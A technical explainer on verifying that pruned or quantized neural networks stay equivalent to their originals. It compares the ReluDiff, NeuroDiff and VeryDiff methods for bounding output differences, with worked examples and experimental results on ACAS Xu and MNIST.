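Labels can change while test accuracy barely moves, as Rane's 8-bit conversion showed. The same happens after pruning and retraining. Teuber and colleagues pruned MNIST networks and retrained them to recover their accuracy. One network scored 96.54% on the test images both before pruning and after losing 21% of its weights and being retrained. Across this family of pruned networks, their tool still found inputs close to known images that received different labels in 152 of 2,400 test cases. If two networks are top-1 equivalent on a region that contains the whole test set, however, their test accuracies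 must be equal.

Robustness is a property of one network. If f assigns class i to an image, it is robust on a box around that image when

fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) > 0 for every x in the box and every other class j

Robustness compares one network's outputs across many inputs, while equivalence compares two networks' outputs on the same input. A network is always equivalent to itself, even if small changes to an input alter its label. Two networks can also both be robust on the same box of inputs and disagree everywhere in it, for example if one labels every image there a 3 and the other labels them all an 8.

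If f gives the same label throughout a box, as can happen when the box is small, then f' is Top-1 equivalent to f there exactly when f' also gives that label throughout. An ordinary robustness verifier can then check equivalence by examining f' alone. A verifier needs to compare the two networks' labels only where f's label changes within the region, or where nobody has been able to prove that it doesn't.

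The confidence threshold comes from work on robustness. Teuber and colleagues credit it to Athavale and colleagues, who require a network to give the same label after small changes to any input it classifies with high confidence. That property can cover the full input space, but it concerns only a single network.

Other methods compare two runs of the same network on different inputs. *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) uses this comparison to study properties such as monotonicity, which can mean that raising a particular input never lowers the output. Another such property is resistance to a universal perturbation, a single change that an attacker can add to many inputs. The paper's method, DiffPoly, computes bounds on the difference between the runs at every layer, and its verifier, RaVeN, combines these bounds with linear programs.

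This looks much like differential verification, but the difference has another source. Before the first ReLU, two runs of one network on inputs x₁ and x₂ differ by

W(x₂ − x₁)

while two networks given the same input x differ by

(W' − W)x + (b' − b)

DiffPoly assumes that both runs use the same weights, so it cannot compare f with f'. Teuber and colleagues therefore left RaVeN out of their experiments.

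### Choosing the input region

Each of these properties holds or fails on a particular region of inputs. For images, that region is usually a small box around a known example. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue that such boxes are an "overfitted specification" because they cover only the neighbourhoods of images already collected. They report that on MNIST, the neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images.

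The cause is that these boxes measure distance by the largest change in any single pixel. In one of their examples, changing the pixels of a training image by no more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network misread the digit. A box on which the network is robust must therefore be smaller than that. The MNIST boxes that Teuber and colleagues used for pixel changes of this kind were smaller still, allowing each pixel to shift by at most 6 of 255 grey levels, or about 0.024. But another person's handwriting can easily turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 1.

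Geng and colleagues propose defining the region by which neurons are on or off. They look for neurons that are nearly always on, or nearly always off, for training images of one digit, and take the region to be all inputs that produce the same pattern. Patterns that they could verify covered up to 84% of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) repeats the criticism of small boxes, calling them "extremely overfitted", and reports that a pattern learned from three images together covers a much larger region than the three separate patterns combined. These patterns specify one network. Comparing two would require choosing which network's neurons define the region, since the same input may switch on different neurons in f and f'.

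The criticism of small boxes also applies to equivalence, but the limit on their size is different. A robustness box can't include any image that the network misclassifies, while a region for equivalence can, as long as both networks misclassify the image in the same way.

Teuber and colleagues share the concern about small boxes, but argue that a verifier usually cannot prove Top-1 equivalence over a large region, since a pruned network always behaves differently from the original somewhere. In the example with classes A and B, any region large enough to contain inputs of both classes also contains the boundary between them. If compression moves that boundary even slightly, the inputs between its old and new positions change label, and Top-1 equivalence fails.

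Equivalence of scores may need a larger tolerance as the region grows, but it does not fail at a boundary. The score of A changes by −0.1x, so a tolerance just above 0.1 is enough on [0, 1], while [0, 100] requires one above 10.

The confidence threshold lets the region stay large by excluding inputs on which f is unsure. Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks that classify particle jets from 16 measurements, with boxes extending up to three standard deviations from the mean in every input. Boxes this large make most sense when there are few inputs and each has a distinct meaning, as with the five inputs of ACAS Xu. Even then, a box lets each input vary independently, so it can include combinations of measurements that never occur. A disagreement on one of those combinations refutes the property, even though it would never affect a user.

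## Tracking the difference between paired neurons with intervals

ReluDiff proves the simplest of these properties, that one chosen score changes by less than ε everywhere in a box of inputs. It works through both networks together, one layer at a time. For each pair of neurons, it computes a range for the value in f, a range for the value in f' and a range for the difference between them. The value ranges come from the symbolic interval analysis that ReluVal applies to a single network. Paulsen and colleagues added the range for the difference, which ReluDiff calculates from the differences in the previous layer instead of subtracting one value range from the other.

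### The affine step

Take a single connection between two neurons. Let a be the earlier neuron's output in f and a' its counterpart's output in f', and let w and w' be the weights of the connection. It contributes wa to the next neuron in f and w'a' in f'. Adding and subtracting w'a separates the difference into two parts:

w'a' − wa = (w'a' − w'a) + (w'a − wa) = w'(a' − a) + (w' − w)a

In words:

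new difference = modified weight × old difference + weight change × reference neuron's value

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference due to the changed weight. Summing over all connections into a neuron gives the difference d between the inputs of the two ReLUs. If the biases differ, the sum also includes b' − b, which Teuber and colleagues write out in their version of the rule.

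This is an exact identity, so for known numbers it gives the same answer as plain subtraction. It helps when the verifier has only ranges. Suppose that a lies between 0 and 10, that a' is larger than a by at most 0.1 and never smaller, and that the weight has changed from 3 to 3.01. Then wa lies in [0, 30] and w'a' in [0, 30.401], and subtracting these ranges gives

[0, 30.401] − [0, 30] = [−30, 30.401]

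The rule gives

3.01 × [0, 0.1] + 0.01 × [0, 10] = [0, 0.401]

The wide range of a is now multiplied only by the weight change, 0.01. If the verifier had overestimated that range as [0, 20], the bound on the difference would grow by only 0.1. ReluDiff can therefore compute tight difference bounds from rather loose value bounds, as long as the weights have changed little.

Adding and subtracting wa' instead gives w(a' − a) + (w' − w)a'. Teuber and colleagues use this form, in which the weight change multiplies the modified neuron's value.

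Both networks receive the same input, so the difference entering the first layer is zero, and any difference between paired neurons in that layer comes from the changed weights and biases.

### Nine cases for a pair of ReLUs

A ReLU neuron can be on throughout the region, off throughout the region, or unstable. A pair of neurons therefore has nine possible combinations. Write n and n' for the inputs to the two ReLUs, so that d = n' − n, and suppose the verifier has these ranges:

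- n lies in [l, u]
- n' lies in [l', u']
- d lies in [p, q]

When both neurons are stable, the difference after the ReLUs is exact: 0 if both are off, d if both are on, n' if only the neuron in f' is on, and −n if only the neuron in f is on. ReluDiff can keep these as linear expressions in the network's inputs, which lets terms cancel in later layers.

In the other five combinations at least one neuron is unstable, and ReluDiff falls back on numerical bounds. In the two simple cases, one neuron is off and the other is unstable. If the neuron in f is off, the difference is its counterpart's output, which lies in [0, u']. If the counterpart is off, the difference lies in [−u, 0].

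That leaves the three combinations in which one neuron is unstable and the other is on or also unstable. Subtracting the two output ranges would again treat n and n' as if they could vary independently. Paulsen and colleagues avoid this by substituting n' = n + d, or equally n = n' − d:

ReLU(n') − ReLU(n) = ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n) = ReLU(n') − ReLU(n' − d)

**The reference neuron is on and its counterpart is unstable.** Since n is positive, ReLU(n) = n, and the difference is ReLU(n + d) − n. If n + d is at least 0, this equals d. Otherwise the modified neuron outputs 0 and the difference is −n. The condition n + d ≥ 0 is the same as d ≥ −n, so in both situations the answer is the larger of the two quantities:

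ReLU(n + d) − n = max(−n, d)

The modified neuron cannot output less than zero, so its output can fall by at most n, however far its input falls. Applying the formula to ranges means taking the maximum of the lower ends and the maximum of the upper ends, which gives [max(−u, p), max(−l, q)].

For example, suppose n lies in [1, 5] and d is exactly −2, so n' lies in [−1, 3]. Subtracting the output ranges gives [0, 3] − [1, 5] = [−5, 2]. The formula gives [max(−5, −2), max(−1, −2)] = [−2, −1], which is the true range.

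**The reference neuron is unstable and its counterpart is on.** Now ReLU(n') = n', and the same argument gives

n' − ReLU(n' − d) = min(n', d)

with the range [min(l', p), min(u', q)].

**Both neurons are unstable.** Paulsen and colleagues prove the bounds for this case by working through the signs of n, n' and d, but a shorter argument also works. ReLU never decreases and its slope is never more than 1, so the difference after the ReLUs lies between 0 and d, whichever sign d has. The modified neuron's output lies between 0 and u', and the reference neuron's between 0 and u, so the difference also lies between −u and u'. Combining these two ranges gives the last row of the table.

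| Neuron in f | Neuron in f' | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| Off | On | n' |
| Off | Unstable | [0, u'] |
| On | Off | −n |
| On | On | d |
| On | Unstable | [max(−u, p), max(−l, q)] |
| Unstable | Off | [−u, 0] |
| Unstable | On | [min(l', p), min(u', q)] |
| Unstable | Unstable | Lower end: 0 if p ≥ 0, otherwise max(p, −u). Upper end: 0 if q ≤ 0, otherwise min(q, u') |

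The algorithm printed in the paper is slightly weaker than the last row because it uses u' as the upper end, instead of min(q, u'), when d can have either sign. According to a footnote, Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tighter bound when they submitted the paper. The proof is in the appendix.

The tighter version can give a much narrower difference bound. In the earlier example, f(x) = max(0, 2.1x) and f'(x) = max(0, 2x) for x in [−1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable, and d = −0.1x lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The printed algorithm gives a difference bound of [−0.1, 2], while the tighter version gives [−0.1, 0.1]. Using only intervals, the tighter version comes much closer to the true range, [−0.1, 0], than separate zonotopes did. Paulsen and Wang later described ReluDiff with an example in which d lies in [−0.4, 0.4] before the ReLUs and the difference bound is still [−0.4, 0.4] after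 them, which requires the tighter version.

### The worked example

In the paper's example, x₁ lies in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], and rounding the weights to whole numbers changes the first hidden layer as follows:

- First pair: 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ becomes 2x₁ − 2x₂
- Second pair: 1.1x₁ + x₂ becomes x₁ + x₂

For the first pair, both weights have increased by 0.1 (from 1.9 to 2 and from −2.1 to −2). The old difference is zero, so the affine rule gives

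0.1 × [4, 6] + 0.1 × [1, 5] = [0.4, 0.6] + [0.1, 0.5] = [0.5, 1.1]

The reference neuron's input lies in [−2.9, 9.3] and the modified neuron's in [−2, 10], so both are unstable. Since d is always positive, the last row of the table gives [0, 1.1] for the difference after the ReLUs. This range is exact because both endpoints are reached: at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5 both neurons output 0, and at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5 they output 0.9 and 2. Subtracting the two output ranges would have given [0, 10] − [0, 9.3] = [−9.3, 10], more than 17 times as wide.

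For the second pair, only the weight of x₁ has changed, by −0.1, so the difference is −0.1x₁, which lies in [−0.6, −0.4]. Both neurons are on throughout the region, so the ReLUs don't change this difference.

These differences then become the "old differences" for the next layer. To see the effect, imagine a next-layer neuron that simply adds the two outputs, with weights of 1 in both networks. There is no weight change at this layer, so the new difference is

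[0, 1.1] + [−0.6, −0.4] = [−0.6, 0.7]

The true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The bound is too wide because ReluDiff kept only the interval [0, 1.1]. When both neurons of the first pair are on, their difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. If ReluDiff had kept this expression, the 0.1x₁ would cancel the −0.1x₁ from the second pair.

The actual example has a second hidden layer with two neurons and then a single output. Paulsen and colleagues report these bounds on the output difference after one pass:

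| Method | Bound on the output difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal on each network separately, then subtraction | [−25.76, 22.93] | 48.69 |
| ReluVal's symbolic bounds on the product network | [−21.36, 19.13] | 40.49 |
| ReluDiff | [−0.53, 6.81] | 7.34 |

The bound for the product network seems to be for f − f' rather than f' − f. Reversing the subtraction would swap and negate the bound's ends but leave its width the same. ReluDiff's bound is 5.5 times narrower. It proves that f' never falls more than 0.53 below f on this region, but it would not prove ε-equivalence for ε = 1.

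When ReluDiff has to split the region, it compares the gradients of the two networks to choose one input, halves that input's range, and runs the forward pass again on each part. The whole region is verified once every part has been verified.

The forward pass is sound because every step over-approximates, but rounding errors in the implementation could still exclude a true value from a range. ReluDiff prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which may widen the ranges.

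### What the two networks must have in common

ReluDiff requires f and f' to have the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each layer, so only the weights may differ. It pairs each neuron in f with the one in the same position in f'. Both networks must also be fully connected and use ReLU throughout. Paulsen and colleagues see no major obstacle to supporting convolutional networks or other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, but they did not test this. The affine rule would stay the same, but each new activation function would need its own bounds in place of the nine cases.

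The proofs remain valid however the neurons are paired, but the bounds are useful only if paired neurons behave alike. For example, one network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, and a second might be identical except that its two hidden neurons are in the opposite order. The networks compute the same function, but ReluDiff would pair ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x), and for x in [−1, 1] each pair would get a difference bound of [−1, 1]. The output weights, 1 and −1, are also swapped, so each changes by 2. The affine rule then gives an output difference of [−4, 4]. Analysing the networks separately and subtracting gives [−2, 2], so tracking the differences produces a looser bound here.

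Quantization and pruning tools normally leave the neurons in order, so this problem does not arise with them. It could arise when comparing networks with the same layout that were trained on slightly different data, another use that Paulsen and Wang suggest. If the two training runs start from different random weights, nothing makes neurons in the same position learn the same task.

### The 2020 experiments

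Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks, making each f' by truncating the original network's weights to 16 bits. In each of the 842 verification problems, the task was to prove that the score of one target class changes by less than ε on one input region.

- **ACAS Xu:** 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. There were 142 problems, with input regions taken from earlier work on verifying these networks. Scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, and ε was 0.05.
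- **MNIST:** three networks, with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons, 2 of 512 and 4 of 1,024. Each had 200 problems based on 100 test images, half with shifts of up to 3 grey levels in every pixel and half with three freely varying pixels. Scores typically range from −10 to 10, and ε was 1.
- **Human activity recognition:** one network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, which uses 561 statistics from a smartphone's motion sensors to tell activities such as walking and sitting apart. There were 100 problems, in which every input could shift by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores range from −20 to 20, and ε was 0.25.

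ReluVal and DeepPoly ran on the same problems, encoded as product networks. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem, and tools that could run in parallel had up to 10 threads. The table shows how many problems each tool proved.

| Problems | Total | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST 3 × 100, all pixels | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST 2 × 512, all pixels | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
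| MNIST 4 × 1,024, all pixels | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, all three networks, three pixels | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Human activity recognition | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All problems | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 properties, and no other tool proved more than 413. The three-pixel properties were easy, and all three tools proved most of them. The gap was proportionally larger on the other 542, of which ReluDiff proved 445, ReluVal 116 and DeepPoly 42.

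ReluDiff was also much faster, even on problems that the other tools could solve. For the three-pixel problems on the largest MNIST network, it took about 5 minutes in total, compared with almost 14 hours for DeepPoly and more than 25 hours for ReluVal.

ReluDiff is faster mostly because it splits the input region fewer times. On one ACAS Xu property, which covered 42 networks, ReluDiff finished in under a minute, while ReluVal took more than six hours. ReluDiff checked about 66,000 parts of the input region and ReluVal more than 66 million. On average, ReluDiff could prove a part after about 14 halvings, while ReluVal needed about 29. Each halving can double the number of parts, so even a moderate improvement in the bounds saves a great deal of work.

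The effect of tracking differences shows more directly in a single pass, before any splitting. On the largest MNIST network with all pixels shifting, ReluDiff's output bounds were nearly 100 times tighter than ReluVal's and about 10 times tighter than DeepPoly's. DeepPoly approximates each unstable ReLU more closely with linear bounds than ReluDiff does with plain numbers, so on these networks bounding the difference directly evidently mattered more than bounding each ReLU well.

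On the same network, ReluDiff failed to prove 78 of the 100 all-pixel problems. The interval for a difference widens when many uncertain terms are added, and each neuron after the first hidden layer adds up 1,024 of them. ReluDiff proved all 100 problems for the human activity network in 29 seconds, even though that network has more inputs and neurons than ACAS Xu. It has only one hidden layer, so the differences have little opportunity to grow.

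These results all involve a very mild form of compression. A standard 16-bit floating-point number keeps 11 significant binary digits, so truncation changes a typical weight by less than 0.1%. This keeps the weight-change term in the affine rule tiny, which is the best case for ReluDiff. Pruning a connection changes its weight by 100%, and the experiments included no pruned, retrained or 8-bit networks. Teuber and colleagues, who tested pruned networks with their own tool, VeryDiff, warn that larger weight differences can reduce the speed advantage of differential methods.

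Later work has improved on these results. Within the same year, Paulsen and Wang gave ReluDiff tighter value ranges, taken from the single-network verifier Neurify, and reran it on a different computer. On the ACAS Xu property that had caused most of the original failures, it proved 44 of the 45 networks, up from 28. But when they reduced the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01, the upgraded ReluDiff proved only 15 of the 45, while their new tool, NeuroDiff, proved 41. VeryDiff has since proved more than NeuroDiff on both ACAS Xu and MNIST. According to Paulsen and Wang, ReluDiff's main weakness is that it replaces a linear expression with plain numbers whenever a neuron is unstable.

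## Tighter bounds: writing the difference as a linear function

An interval gives the smallest and largest values of a difference, but not the inputs that produce them. Paulsen and Wang use an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−2, 2]. Rounding changes the input of one hidden neuron from 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂. The difference between the two ReLU inputs is d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. The neuron is unstable in both networks, and ReluDiff's bound on the difference between its outputs is also [−0.4, 0.4].

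This bound allows a difference of 0.4 at every input, even where x₁ = x₂ and both neurons output 0. NeuroDiff keeps part of the dependence on x₁ and x₂ by enclosing the output difference between two linear functions of the inputs.

### Two lines around the difference

Let r be the difference after the ReLUs:

r = ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n)

As in ReluDiff's rule for two unstable neurons, r lies between 0 and d, so it is at most max(0, d) and at least min(0, d). Both functions bend at d = 0, so the verifier has to replace them with straight lines.

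Suppose d lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The graph of max(0, d) bends upwards, so the line that joins its two ends never falls below it. The ends are 0 at d = l and u at d = u, which gives the upper bound

r ≤ u(d − l) / (u − l)

The graph of min(0, d) bends downwards, so the line that joins its ends never rises above it. Those ends are l at d = l and 0 at d = u, which gives the lower bound

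r ≥ l(u − d) / (u − l)

In the example, l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, so the two lines are 0.5d + 0.2 and 0.5d − 0.2. Substituting d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ turns them into 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2 and 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2.

| Value of d | Interval bound on r | Linear bounds on r | Possible values of r, given d |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0 | −0.4 to 0 |
| 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 |
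| 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |

The gap between the lines is −l at one end and u at the other, so on average it is half the width of the interval [l, u]. But this brings no benefit at the neuron itself, because the lowest point of the lower line is l and the highest point of the upper line is u, so converting the lines back into numbers gives [l, u] again. ReluDiff's interval rule can even give tighter bounds for a single pair of neurons, because it also uses the largest output of each neuron, while these two formulas use only the range of d.

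The benefit comes in the next layer. Imagine a neuron there that adds r to the difference from another pair, which is on throughout the region and differs by −0.1x₁. With intervals, the sum is

[−0.4, 0.4] + [−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.6, 0.6]

With linear bounds, half of the 0.1x₁ term cancels. The sum lies between −0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2 and −0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2, so it is in [−0.4, 0.4]. The true range is [−0.2, 0.2].

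In deeper layers, the verifier has only a lower and an upper expression for d instead of an exact one. NeuroDiff applies the upper formula to the upper expression, using that expression's own range as l and u, and treats the lower expression the same way. An upper expression that is never negative stays as it is, and one that is never positive becomes 0.

The bounds can be tighter when one neuron of the pair is on. If the neuron in f' is on, then r = min(n', d), which is never more than d, so the upper expression for d is also an upper bound for r. If the neuron in f is on, then r = max(−n, d), so the lower expression for d is also a lower bound for r. The opposite bound can be tighter too. Suppose the input to the neuron in f is always at least 1, and d lies in [−2, 0.5]. Then r is at most max(−1, d), so the upper line can start from −1 at d = −2, instead of from 0 as in the general formula.

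### Naming the error at a hidden neuron

The gap between the two lines is an error that later layers can enlarge. Suppose r reaches a later neuron by two paths, which contribute 3r and −2r. The total is simply r, but a verifier that has only the two lines must use the upper line for the first path and the lower line for the second:

3(0.5d + 0.2) − 2(0.5d − 0.2) = 0.5d + 1

The correct upper bound is 0.5d + 0.2, so the constant has become five times too large.

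NeuroDiff can prevent this by treating r as an extra input to the network, named x₃. The two paths then contribute 3x₃ − 2x₃ = x₃, and the tool replaces x₃ with the lines only at the end.

Each named variable adds a column to the matrices that NeuroDiff multiplies, and this multiplication takes up most of its running time. To keep substitution fast, NeuroDiff doesn't let one named variable refer to another. When it names a neuron in a later layer, it first replaces any earlier named variables in that neuron's bounds with their own linear bounds, so errors that might have cancelled later no longer can.

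NeuroDiff therefore introduces variables for only some of the unstable neurons, starting with those in the earliest layers, because their errors pass through more subsequent layers. It sets the number of variables by adding 1/k for each unstable neuron in layer k. With 100 unstable neurons in each of three layers, this gives 100 + 50 + 33 = 183 variables.

The rest of Paulsen and Wang's example has two hidden layers of two neurons and a single output. They report the following bounds on the output difference:

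| Method | Bound on f' − f | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify on each network separately, then subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] | 5.67 |
| Linear difference bounds | [−1.97, 1.42] | 3.39 |
| Linear difference bounds and one named variable | [−1.65, 1.18] | 2.83 |

### What NeuroDiff proved

Paulsen and Wang tested NeuroDiff on the 49 networks from the ReluDiff experiments, again with weights truncated to 16 bits. Their baseline was the upgraded ReluDiff, which uses the same value ranges as NeuroDiff, so any improvement had to come from the new treatment of differences. Each problem had a 30-minute time limit.

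At the original tolerance of 0.05, NeuroDiff proved all 143 ACAS Xu problems and the upgraded ReluDiff proved 141, so the problems had become too easy to distinguish the tools. At a tolerance of 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 and ReluDiff proved 91.

On the largest MNIST network, which has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, NeuroDiff handled larger input regions than ReluDiff. When every pixel could shift, NeuroDiff handled shifts of up to 6 grey levels, while ReluDiff began to have difficulty at 4. Because there are 784 pixels, the input region for shifts of 6 has about 10¹³⁸ times the volume of the region for shifts of 4. In the other test, a few randomly chosen pixels could take any value. With 21 free pixels, NeuroDiff proved all 100 problems and ReluDiff proved 30. With 24, NeuroDiff proved 99 and ReluDiff proved 1.

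Paulsen and Wang also measured how much each technique contributed. The next table gives the average bound on the output difference for this network after a single pass, without splitting. The tolerance in these problems was 1.

| Shift in every pixel | Upgraded ReluDiff | Linear bounds only | Named variables only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
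| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

At a shift of 8, named variables barely help on their own, but adding them to the linear bounds cuts the average from 2.39 to 1.30. Paulsen and Wang observe that named variables work well alone only when much of the network is already stable. The combination probably helps because, without the linear bounds, a named variable stands for a plain interval, so errors can cancel between paths but the link to the inputs is lost.

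### Three zonotopes in parallel

Zonotopes give every error its own variable from the start, so they don't need a rule for choosing which neurons to name. VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues presented at the TACAS conference in 2025, carries three of them through the layers: Z for the values in f, Z' for the values in f', and D for the difference. (Their paper subtracts in the opposite order, so the signs here are reversed.)

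The three zonotopes share the variables that describe the input. An unstable ReLU in f adds an error variable to Z, and one in f' adds an error variable to Z'. D can use these variables too. D also has its own error variables for errors that arise only when the tool compares two neurons.

At the input layer D is zero. The affine step then uses the same split as before, into the old difference and the change in weights:

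new D = W · D + (W' − W) · Z' + (b' − b)

Here the tool multiplies zonotopes coefficient by coefficient, whereas ReluDiff multiplies ranges. This multiplication adds no new error, and terms with the same variable can cancel.

At the ReLUs, VeryDiff distinguishes the nine combinations of on, off and unstable. In six of them D needs no new error variable:

| Neuron in f | Neuron in f' | Difference after ReLU | New error variable in D |
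|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | No |
| Off | On | Z' | No |
| On | Off | −Z | No |
| On | On | D | No |
| Off | Unstable | Relaxed output of f' | No |
| Unstable | Off | Minus the relaxed output of f | No |
| On | Unstable | D + ReLU(−n'), relaxed | Yes |
| Unstable | On | D − ReLU(−n), relaxed | Yes |
| Unstable | Unstable | Strip that contains both 0 and D | Yes |

When one neuron is off and the other is unstable, the difference is the output of the unstable neuron, up to sign. The tool has already relaxed that output for Z or Z', so it reuses the result in D, including the error variable. ReluDiff would keep only a numerical range here.

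The entries for one neuron on and one unstable follow from the identity ReLU(n') = n' + ReLU(−n'). If the neuron in f is on, the difference is n' + ReLU(−n') − n, which equals d + ReLU(−n'). Only the ReLU(−n') term needs a relaxation, and this term is small when the unstable neuron is on over most of its range.

For two unstable neurons, a zonotope's bounds must be parallel lines, while NeuroDiff's two lines can have different slopes. If d lies in [l, u], the gap between the parallel lines is the larger of u and −l. For d in [−0.1, 0.7], the zonotope's gap is 0.7 throughout, while NeuroDiff's grows from 0.1 to 0.7 as d increases. However, the zonotope keeps the variable for this error through every later layer, which NeuroDiff cannot do.

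The earlier example of f(x) = max(0, 2.1x) and f'(x) = max(0, 2x) on [−1, 1] shows the effect of D. Subtracting separate zonotopes gave a range of −1.1 to 1.05, which raised a false alarm at a tolerance of 0.5. With D, the input difference is −0.1x, and after the ReLUs the zonotope is

−0.05x + 0.05e, with e in [−1, 1]

This lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so the proof succeeds.

### VeryDiff's results for ε-equivalence

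Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned networks, whose weights change far more than in the 16-bit experiments. There were two sets of queries:

- **ACAS Xu:** 306 queries on 45 networks that had lost 5% to 30% of their neurons, with ε = 0.05.
- **MNIST:** 701 queries on one network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which had lost 5% of its neurons, with ε = 1. Either every pixel could shift by 3 to 6 grey levels, or 15 to 24 pixels could take any value.

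Each tool had two minutes per query on a single processor thread. The two general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, received a product network. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds for a single network and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. According to Teuber and colleagues, it was the fastest verifier in the 2024 VNN-COMP competition, and Marabou was the fastest that used no graphics processor. The comparison also included their own equivalence checker from 2021, NNEquiv, which doesn't track differences.

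| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | MNIST: proved | MNIST: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu queries, but left 287 MNIST queries open. It proved twice as many MNIST queries as α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues attribute the extra counterexamples to the attack methods α,β-CROWN runs at the start, which search directly for a bad input. VeryDiff does not yet have such methods.

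They then switched off the difference zonotope and left the rest of the tool unchanged, so that VeryDiff subtracted Z from Z'. On MNIST, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23, and the weaker version failed entirely on the larger regions. On ACAS Xu, the number fell only from 150 to 149. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so splitting the region can make up for loose bounds. That is much harder with the hundreds of varying inputs in an MNIST query.

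In the separate comparison with NeuroDiff, where both tools checked only one output, the results were:

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved, of 338 | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | MNIST: proved, of 1,089 | MNIST: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 169 | 161 | 457 | 242 |
| NeuroDiff | 121 | 79 | 410 | 48 |

These MNIST queries covered three networks, the largest with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. On queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 43 on ACAS Xu and 4.5 on MNIST. VeryDiff's lead in MNIST proofs is a modest 11%. On these networks, tracking differences at all evidently matters more than the choice between NeuroDiff's lines and VeryDiff's zonotopes.

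### Is a general verifier enough?

Paulsen and colleagues concluded in 2020 that general verifiers handle product networks badly. Teuber and colleagues report that Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged this view in 2024 with a method that relies on product networks and α,β-CROWN. If a general verifier is good enough, there is little reason to build and maintain a specialised tool.

Teuber and colleagues reply that their experiments "conclusively" show that specialised tools are better for networks with similar weights. They didn't run Habeeb and Prabhakar's program, saying they had already compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN.

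The ACAS Xu results do little to settle this question. VeryDiff proved 150 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 121, but VeryDiff without difference tracking proved 149. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN must come from other parts of the tool, such as the speed of each pass or the way it splits the region.

The MNIST results are much better evidence. VeryDiff completed 23 proofs without difference tracking and 352 with it, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN. Tracking the difference therefore more than made up for VeryDiff's weaker bounds on the individual networks.

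Still, "conclusively" is too strong, because the MNIST queries all concern one small network and one pruned version of it. The test also limited α,β-CROWN, which normally runs on a graphics processor, to a single processor thread, with settings that devoted 80% of its time to refining the bounds of individual neurons. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN was the better tool for finding disagreements.

The two approaches also combine well. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) computed value ranges with α-CROWN, the bounding method behind α,β-CROWN, and passed them to an extended VeryDiff that tracked the difference. A difference bound still depends on the value ranges of the individual networks, so better ranges from a general verifier improve the specialised tool's difference bounds.

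### Curved activations and recurrent networks

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but many networks use smooth curves such as the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

A single neuron's output σ(x) depends only on x, but the difference σ(x + d) − σ(x) depends on both x and d. For example, if d = 1, the difference is 0.245 at x = −0.5, where the step crosses the steepest part of the sigmoid, and only 0.004 at x = 5, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A bound that used only d would have to allow for a difference of 0.245 at every x.

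Optimising over two variables for every pair of neurons would be slow. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to one variable. The sigmoid always rises, so the output difference grows with d, and its minimum is at the smallest d and its maximum at the largest. With d fixed, the graph of the output difference against x is a single hump (or a dip, if d is negative) centred on x = −d/2, so the extreme values can occur only at the centre or at an end of the range of x. The sign of d and the position of the centre give twelve cases, each with a ready formula.

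Suppose x lies in [0, 2] and d in [0.5, 1]. Both centres are to the left of the range, so the smallest difference is at x = 2 and the largest at x = 0:

- Minimum: σ(2.5) − σ(2) = 0.043
- Maximum: σ(1) − σ(0) = 0.231

Subtracting the two output ranges would have given −0.258 to 0.453. DiffRNN's bound is exact for this box, but like ReluDiff's, it is an interval, so it doesn't capture how the difference depends on the inputs.

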